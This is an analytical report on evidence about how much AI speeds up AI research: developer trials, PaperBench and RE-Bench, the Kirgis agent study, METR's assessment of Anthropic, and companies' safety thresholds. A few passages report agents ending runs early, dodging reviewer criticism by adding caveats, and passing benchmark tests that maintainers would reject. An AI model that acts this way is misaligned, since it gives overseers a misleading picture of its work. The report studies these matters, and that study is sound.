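After adjusting for engineers' seniority and usual coding hours, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut task time by 21%, a task speedup of about 1.27. This estimate is not statistically significant, since its margin of error runs from 40% less time to 3% more, although the unadjusted difference between the two groups was significant. Engineers who coded for at least five hours a day seemed to gain more from AI, but the sample was too small to be sure.

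Google and METR got opposite results with tools less than a year apart, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Google's trial favoured AI by using engineers who had never seen the code and by timing them only until the tests passed. METR's developers had years of experience with their code, and their times included the work that followed review.

The Google team was evaluating its own company's tools, which it acknowledges as a risk. Random assignment limits how much a team's hopes can affect the result. The team also published a weaker result than the 56% from the Copilot trial, though a company can still choose which trials to publish.

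Google also runs randomised experiments on individual features, some with over 10,000 engineers in each group. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe one in which a clearer display of suggested edits cut the time engineers spent reviewing them by 7%. These experiments last weeks and mostly compare two versions of a tool. Because a long experiment would leave some engineers without a feature, Google estimated the 17.5% rise in submitted changes by comparing adopters with non-adopters. Coding time per change didn't fall significantly in that comparison, so the adopters seem to have submitted more changes by spending more time coding.

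None of the three companies appears to have published a randomised trial of 2026 agents with its own staff. They could run one by giving a new internal model to a random half of their researchers for the first month while the other half kept using the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the difference between the halves would show how much the new model improves on the old one.

### RE-Bench, PaperBench and the effect of the time limit

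In METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, AI agents and recruited experts worked on the same seven research engineering problems under time limits, and software scored the results. The agents did better than the experts under short time limits and worse under long ones, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents. The choice of time limit can therefore determine which group scores higher.

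OpenAI found the same pattern in PaperBench, a test in which agents have to replicate 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference from scratch. An AI judge checks each attempt against a detailed list of requirements, which OpenAI wrote with one of that paper's authors. For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning (*PaperBench*, 2025). They made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks.

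OpenAI's o1 model led in the first hours because it could write a lot of code quickly, while the people were probably still reading the paper. But its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On a matched subset of papers, the people scored 41% and o1 scored 27%.

Raising the time limit from 12 to 36 hours increased o1's average score over all 20 papers only from 24% to 26%. How OpenAI set up the agent mattered much more. When o1 could end its run early, it often did, and it scored only 13%. The change that prevented this lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21% to 16%, so a single setup can favour one model over another.

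Several choices favoured the people. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and OpenAI used the best of three people's attempts but averaged the agent's runs. They could also use AI assistants, so their 41% score includes any help they got from the AI of the time.

There is little direct evidence of how today's models would do on either test, and the September 2026 survey found no later results for either comparison. METR included RE-Bench in the tasks it uses to measure how long a job agents can handle, and by early 2026 the best agents had little room left to improve on an expanded version of that set. Agents have also made large gains on similar work, such as Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a training program. The experts' lead at long time limits has probably disappeared on at least some of the RE-Bench problems.

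*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports the newest full set of PaperBench scores. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, averaged 29%, and the best system scored 34%. Both are below the human 41%, but they cover all 20 papers and come from a different AI judge. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 1.5% on one paper to 57% on another, so an average over three or four papers could be far from the average over 20. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, but comparable PaperBench scores for them don't seem to exist.

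Cost is one reason the human results are so old. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Some researchers avoid this cost by using work that people have already done for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), for example, compares how agents and people develop solutions to ten of these competitions. On the simpler version of MLE-Bench, a test built from Kaggle competitions, GPT-5.5 did well enough to earn a medal in 68% of cases, and the best system did so in 82%. These are strong results against the people who entered at the time, but many of the competitions are old and fairly simple, and public solutions may have ended up in the models' training data.

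### Newer studies of agents and researchers

Agents now often beat humans when the goal is a number that software can calculate. In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic's contest on training a strong model with a weak teacher is another example.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on two open-ended questions, taken from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when new data is making a model less accurate. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000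 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without human help, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Its first ideas resembled the researchers' own early ones, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and never started over. On the personality question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing would work.

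An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agent that its drafts weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It also spent less than half of its $3,000 budget on each question.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, in case their software was holding the agent back. This agent spent more than the earlier one, using its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes.

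The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Some members of the core team also disclosed that they doubt runaway self-improvement is near. Neither bias is likely to have turned good papers into clear rejections. More seriously, no second group of people tried to answer the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on them, and a new human team might have failed too.

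Two papers are a very small sample, but the study is still good evidence that agents that could handle the engineering lacked research judgement in mid-2026. Both companies have released stronger models since the summer, so this may not be true of the newest agents.

*AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) has a more conventional human baseline. Agents and people built AI agents for business jobs such as banking and compliance. Two people attempted each task, with a limit of about four hours, and everyone's work was scored the same way. Opus 4.8 did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks and beat neither person on three, but neither side was consistently ahead.

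The people could use Claude Code with the same model as the agent, Opus 4.8, so the study measures what a person adds to the model more than what a person can do without it. That comparison may be more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent work alone. Comparing the agent with the better of two people favours people, but averaging the agent's score over three successful builds favours the agent, because it leaves out any builds that failed.

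Plans can also look better than they turn out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The models' suggestions in Anthropic's test of next steps in research sessions could likewise turn out worse than they looked.

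### How the designs differ from company reports

| Study | People | Familiarity with the work | AI | Time | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Five years on the project | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Two hours per task on average | Hours worked, including after review |
| Google trial, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | New code, familiar tools | Google's own coding tools | Under two hours on average | Time until tests passed |
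| PaperBench | 8 with or studying for doctorates | Papers they felt confident about | o1 | People: up to four weeks part-time; agent: 36 hours | AI judge with a checklist |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Months on the question | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | People: months; agent: six days | The original authors |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two per task | Had not written the task | Claude Opus 4.8 | People: about four hours | Same procedure for both |
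| Anthropic's weak-teacher contest | Two of the study's researchers | Tuned existing methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | People: seven days; agents: 800 hours in total | Software |

The choice of human participants can bias a comparison for or against the AI. PaperBench set a high human baseline by taking the best of three attempts from people who knew the subject. The baseline in Anthropic's weak-teacher contest was lower, since the two human participants were also running the study.

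People who know a codebase well work faster and gain less from AI, so METR's 2025 trial, whose developers worked on familiar code, probably understates the speedup for newcomers to a project. Employees of an AI company know their code too, which makes them more like METR's developers than like the engineers in Google's trial. But they also write many short scripts for new experiments, where high standards and years of familiarity matter less.

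Almost every outside study is biased against AI because it tests older models. Becker and colleagues published five months after their trial began, and people still cite the result long after developers stopped using those models. Company staff often have a model before its release, and outsiders may not get the same abilities even afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research.

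Outside studies also tend to give agents less computing power. Running Opus 4.8 cost Kirgis and colleagues less than $250 a day per question, while the median OpenAI researcher was spending over $600 a day on agents the same month. Equal time limits leave agents with a much smaller budget than people, because an agent's hour costs much less. At the rates in Anthropic's August contest, one human hour costs as much as 37 agent-hours, and a company would buy the extra hours if they helped. Extra time helped o1 very little on PaperBench, but agents in Anthropic's contests kept improving for days.

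Automatic scoring favours agents. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass a public benchmark's tests. Anthropic's contests scored by software share this bias, so their results probably overstate how well AI would do at producing finished research. METR's trials avoid most of this bias because the developers had to meet their projects' usual standards.

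How a company's staff use agents may matter as much as the model. They can run several agents at once, choose tasks that suit the agents and reorganise a project around them. A trial that times one task at a time misses most of the benefit of working this way. The developers who work this way most are also the least willing to join a trial that takes their agents away, so METR's follow-up is probably least informative about the kind of developer who works at Anthropic or OpenAI.

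These differences suggest that AI speeds up staff at the leading companies by more than the trials found, but they don't show that it speeds up research as a whole as much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs and how much consists of improving a known score. Agents may already be able to do much of the important work if most of it is improving known scores. But if progress depends on choosing the right questions and recognising when an approach has failed, the two rejected papers are better evidence of what limits the companies than any of the contests agents have won.

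## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Most of the outside studies tested models that AI companies' staff had already replaced, and none could measure how fast the newer models were improving. METR had internal data on this for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The estimate measures research acceleration, not how much more staff produce with AI.

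### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and training compute (the computing power used to train models). Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from the assessment, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

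Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat a benchmark test even if it questioned the score. What it knows about these models comes from Anthropic's records and staff.

Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

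### How the capabilities index measures speed

A single benchmark is a poor way to track progress over several years, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to follow longer trends by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare pupils who sat different exams. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known results. A common form of the equation is

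expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points above it scores 73%, and one 30 points above it scores 95%. Old and new models can therefore share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

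Epoch AI designed the index so that a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Although a single score means nothing by itself, this design lets readers compare how fast scores rose in two periods.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public index scores.

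An analyst looks for acceleration by plotting the models' scores against their dates and fitting two straight lines, one up to October 2025 and one after it. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break between the lines and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

METR's main estimate from the real data was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace.

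This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. A one-off jump with Mythos Preview in April, followed by progress at the old pace, could also explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, only 1.0 point above. Mowshowitz argues that the newer internal models rule out this explanation. He notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

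For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date they became available to most employees. Release dates can hide an acceleration. If a company used to release models immediately but then held each new one back longer than the last, so that after a year the delay was three months, outsiders would see a year of progress spread over 15 months. A true acceleration of 1.9 would look like about 1.5.

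### Why the estimate could be far from 1.9

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

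The assumption matters because nobody can directly measure how much harder one benchmark is than another. In the example above, stretching the upper part of the scale by half would turn the later rise of 19 points into 28.5 and raise the acceleration to about 2.9. Shrinking the same part by two fifths would reduce the acceleration to about 1.1, or hardly any.

METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. With *a* at 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one 40 points above it scores 98%, so a few faulty questions could shift a model's estimated ability by several points.

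The estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which would mean less than half as much extra speed. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the combined data could hide some real acceleration.

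The comparison period is another source of doubt. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that the company may have been unusually slow then. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in that period but would normally have risen by 13.5, a later rise of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the earlier rate but only 1.4 times the normal rate.

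For the field as a whole, however, progress in that period was fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Agents could do very little AI research in 2024, so the rate of progress can nearly double without AI doing the research. METR therefore needed other evidence to say what caused the more recent acceleration.

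Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They drew on more than the index, including evidence they couldn't publish, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range reflects METR's view better than the narrower interval around 1.9.

METR is also unsure how far the result applies beyond tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning this limitation.

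### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Computing power is an obvious alternative explanation. In the spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and that more revenue means more money for computing.

Growth in training compute could explain the steeper slope after October 2025 only if compute grew faster than before, because the earlier slope already includes the effect of earlier growth. In Redwood Research's rough model, larger training runs supply about a third of progress, so they would have to contribute four times as much as before to double the overall pace on their own. If a company's training compute had been quadrupling every year, it would now have to grow 256-fold every year, and no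 company could buy chips that fast.

This reasoning applies only to computing power used for training, though. More computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, could help researchers find better methods even if training runs grew no faster than before.

Hiring could also explain part of the acceleration, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI's help they were trying far more of them. Both opinions were informed, but neither researcher could see what the company would have achieved without AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

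METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%. It called this second judgement substantially uncertain.

Kwa's figures on code support the first part of that account. By his simplest formula, the 2.5-fold rise in merged code by the last quarter of 2025 made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. In Redwood Research's model, that gain makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. AI's help with code was therefore too small at that point to explain most of a near doubling.

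The reasons for the 80% figure are much harder to check because Anthropic redacted them, as Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The figure is the team's subjective estimate. If it means AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, and the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

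Most of the AI's help goes to human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but staff described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

### Twelve times as fast at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from more careful surveys. The staff answered the Slack polls with emoji reactions, which colleagues in a channel can usually see.

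Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, Anthropic's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computers and often fail.

Cotra instead started from a doubling of AI progress and asked how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to compensate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened the range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

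If people and computing power for experiments are about equally important for finding better methods, and that computing power follows its old trend, people have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast at everything as they would be without AI. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it agrees well with the Slack polls.

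The answer depends heavily on which of METR's figures is used, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The results in the table come from Redwood Research's formula, with the assumption that AI supplies 80% of the extra speed and no adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Acceleration at Anthropic | Part due to AI alone | Speedup of staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
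| 2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

An acceleration of 1.4, METR's estimate with all developers' models, would require staff to be only about twice as fast. That speedup is close to the cautious estimates based on Anthropic's code in the spring. An acceleration of 2 would require staff to be about four times as fast, or more if Cotra is right that the easy ideas are running out.

The polls also asked about speed rather than value. If the ratio between the two in METR's spring survey held at Anthropic, a twelvefold gain in speed would correspond to a gain in value of about 5.6 to 8 times, and the same formula would make overall progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. A twelvefold answer in the polls is therefore consistent with a doubling of progress, but a sixfold answer would have been about as consistent with it.

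If both figures are roughly right, though, Anthropic was too cautious in April, when it estimated that its staff would have to be about 40 times as productive for overall progress to double.

### Redactions and other doubts about the process

Readers can't check METR's central judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the missing evidence in a table. According to Bot Mutiny, this evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

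Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also defended them on X. He acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

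This defence is convincing for some of the material. A competitor that knew which training methods had recently worked could save months of experiments. A single overall estimate of how fast algorithms were improving seems less useful to a competitor, and the public would have learned a lot from it. Anthropic had redacted nothing in METR's critical review in May, but that review covered far less sensitive data.

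METR had some protection because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic therefore couldn't secretly remove an unwelcome result. METR also says that all the redactions important to its conclusions are described in some form.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers might therefore have disagreed about as much even if they had seen all the evidence.

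METR had also planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached any conclusion. This doesn't affect the estimate of acceleration, but it means nobody outside Anthropic has verified the company's published figures on this split.

One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. This is a sensible precaution, although in such a small team one person's opinion can noticeably influence a subjective figure like the 80%. It also isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high estimate would have fit its chief executive's warnings that AI was speeding up AI development, but it could also have meant stricter safety requirements for the company.

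METR noted another pressure to be gentle, since criticising redactions could reduce its future access to AI companies, but it criticised the redactions anyway. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which also makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

People at METR, including members of the team, still disagree about how strong the conclusion is. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the level of acceleration that its safety policy calls dramatic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

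### Shorter forecasts, and doubts about them

Many forecasters brought their predictions forward within two weeks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) calls for pulling the emergency brakes almost immediately.

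Mowshowitz was less surprised. He points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in a system card six weeks earlier, and that the companies had been describing the same trend for months. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks those who changed their minds were right to, but should have done so sooner. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

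In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) shares several of the doubts about the evidence, citing the redactions, the lower estimate of 1.4 and the focus on tasks with clear answers, but he still considers the central finding significant. He also stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a lot for forecasts, but it is among the hardest to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted the details.

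Brinsa is more worried about how little outsiders get to see. If each model helps build the next, an advance inside a company can affect the following generation before anyone outside knows about it. Mowshowitz would go beyond voluntary access and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

The most dramatic forecasts depend on better models continuing to speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra writes that if this happens, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she also argues that easy ideas run out, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. The main disagreement is over whether that help grows faster than the research gets harder. The 1.9 figure can't settle this because the method fits a single straight line to everything after October 2025. The result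 is an average pace for the whole year, which doesn't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of it or had already begun to slow.

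## How the figures are used to judge safety thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a level of AI help with research at which they plan to have stronger safeguards. Their estimates of speedup therefore help determine when their safety rules apply, and the difference between a speedup of 1.9 and one of 2.1 can matter a great deal. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met its threshold.

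### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic sets its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy and has reworded it several times. In March 2025, it split the threshold into one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and another for AI that could dramatically speed up the field. In February 2026, it changed the test to whether AI could produce two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. In April, it specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers.

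According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Whether either condition has been met is debatable. The first refers to the fastest earlier pace, but METR's twofold estimate compares Anthropic with a period when it may have been unusually slow. For the second, METR's rough guess at AI's share implies that AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is too little if AI must account for the whole doubling, but under Cotra's summary it is enough that progress has doubled and AI plausibly explains it.

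In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning, not evidence that the danger has arrived. The danger it describes is self-reinforcing progress that reaches the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more computing power in a single year. The lower end of that range may be close to the warning level. If a company's models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computing power, doubling that pace would equal a hundredfold increase, and tripling it would equal a thousandfold increase.

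The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the High threshold for self-improvement at a model whose effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. The signs of that would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A High model requires stronger security, and at Critical, OpenAI says it would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

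The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| Company | Level | What it takes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
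| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Met in November 2026 on expected future models; Claude Mythos 5.2 itself below |
| OpenAI | High | The effect of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | GPT-6.2 Astra: reached |
| OpenAI | Critical | Fully automated research, or five times the 2024 pace | GPT-6.2 Astra: below |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Progress "substantially" faster than before | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: below |
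| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | AI can replace any Google team that improves AI | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: below |

If AI doubled the pace at which a company's models improved, the company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Google's framework gives no number for its first level, so whether the company had reached it would depend on what Google considers substantial.

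The companies also base their classifications on different evidence. OpenAI relies heavily on its own tests, such as fixing old bugs from research experiments. It defines High by a model's effect on researchers, and a bug-fixing score is only indirect evidence of that effect. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro partly with METR's RE-Bench. That assessment is a year old and Google has released stronger models since, so it is weak evidence of how the company's current models compare with its thresholds.

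Anthropic combines benchmark trends, tests and staff judgement, and sometimes adds an outside opinion. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR's review is a useful second reading of the data, but most of the data came from Anthropic.

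### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI also has a public target for automating AI research, separate from its safety thresholds. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might completely fail to meet these goals.

OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had reached the first of these. It doesn't appear to have tied the target to a particular test in advance, so the company itself decided whether it had succeeded. Its data on real research tasks give the claim some support. Agents succeeded more often than in January but still often needed help with longer tasks, roughly as one would expect of an intern.

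The same month, GPT-6 Astra scored below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability on its debugging test. Two months later, the company classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High. The "intern" label from September describes which tasks a person can delegate, while the "mid-career engineer" label from November describes how much all of OpenAI's researchers gain.

### Anthropic's August risk report

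Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. These include Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A threshold that applied only to released models would not cover Model 2, even though an internal model can speed up research as much as a public one.

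Brinsa notes that the public version described a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

One piece of evidence was the capabilities index, on which Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz takes that gap to be about a month of progress and suspects that the score understates the capabilities of the model, which Anthropic may have built mainly for internal work.

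CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. All three were well below the 85% that Anthropic expects from a model able to replace its research staff.

However, the company had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the scores are lower than they would be on a full sample of past problems. If the removed problems had been half of the original set, and Model 2 could solve them too, it would have scored about 81% on the full set. The 85% line applies to the harder set that remained, so it can't be compared directly with the 81%.

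The private version of the report, which METR could read, was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".
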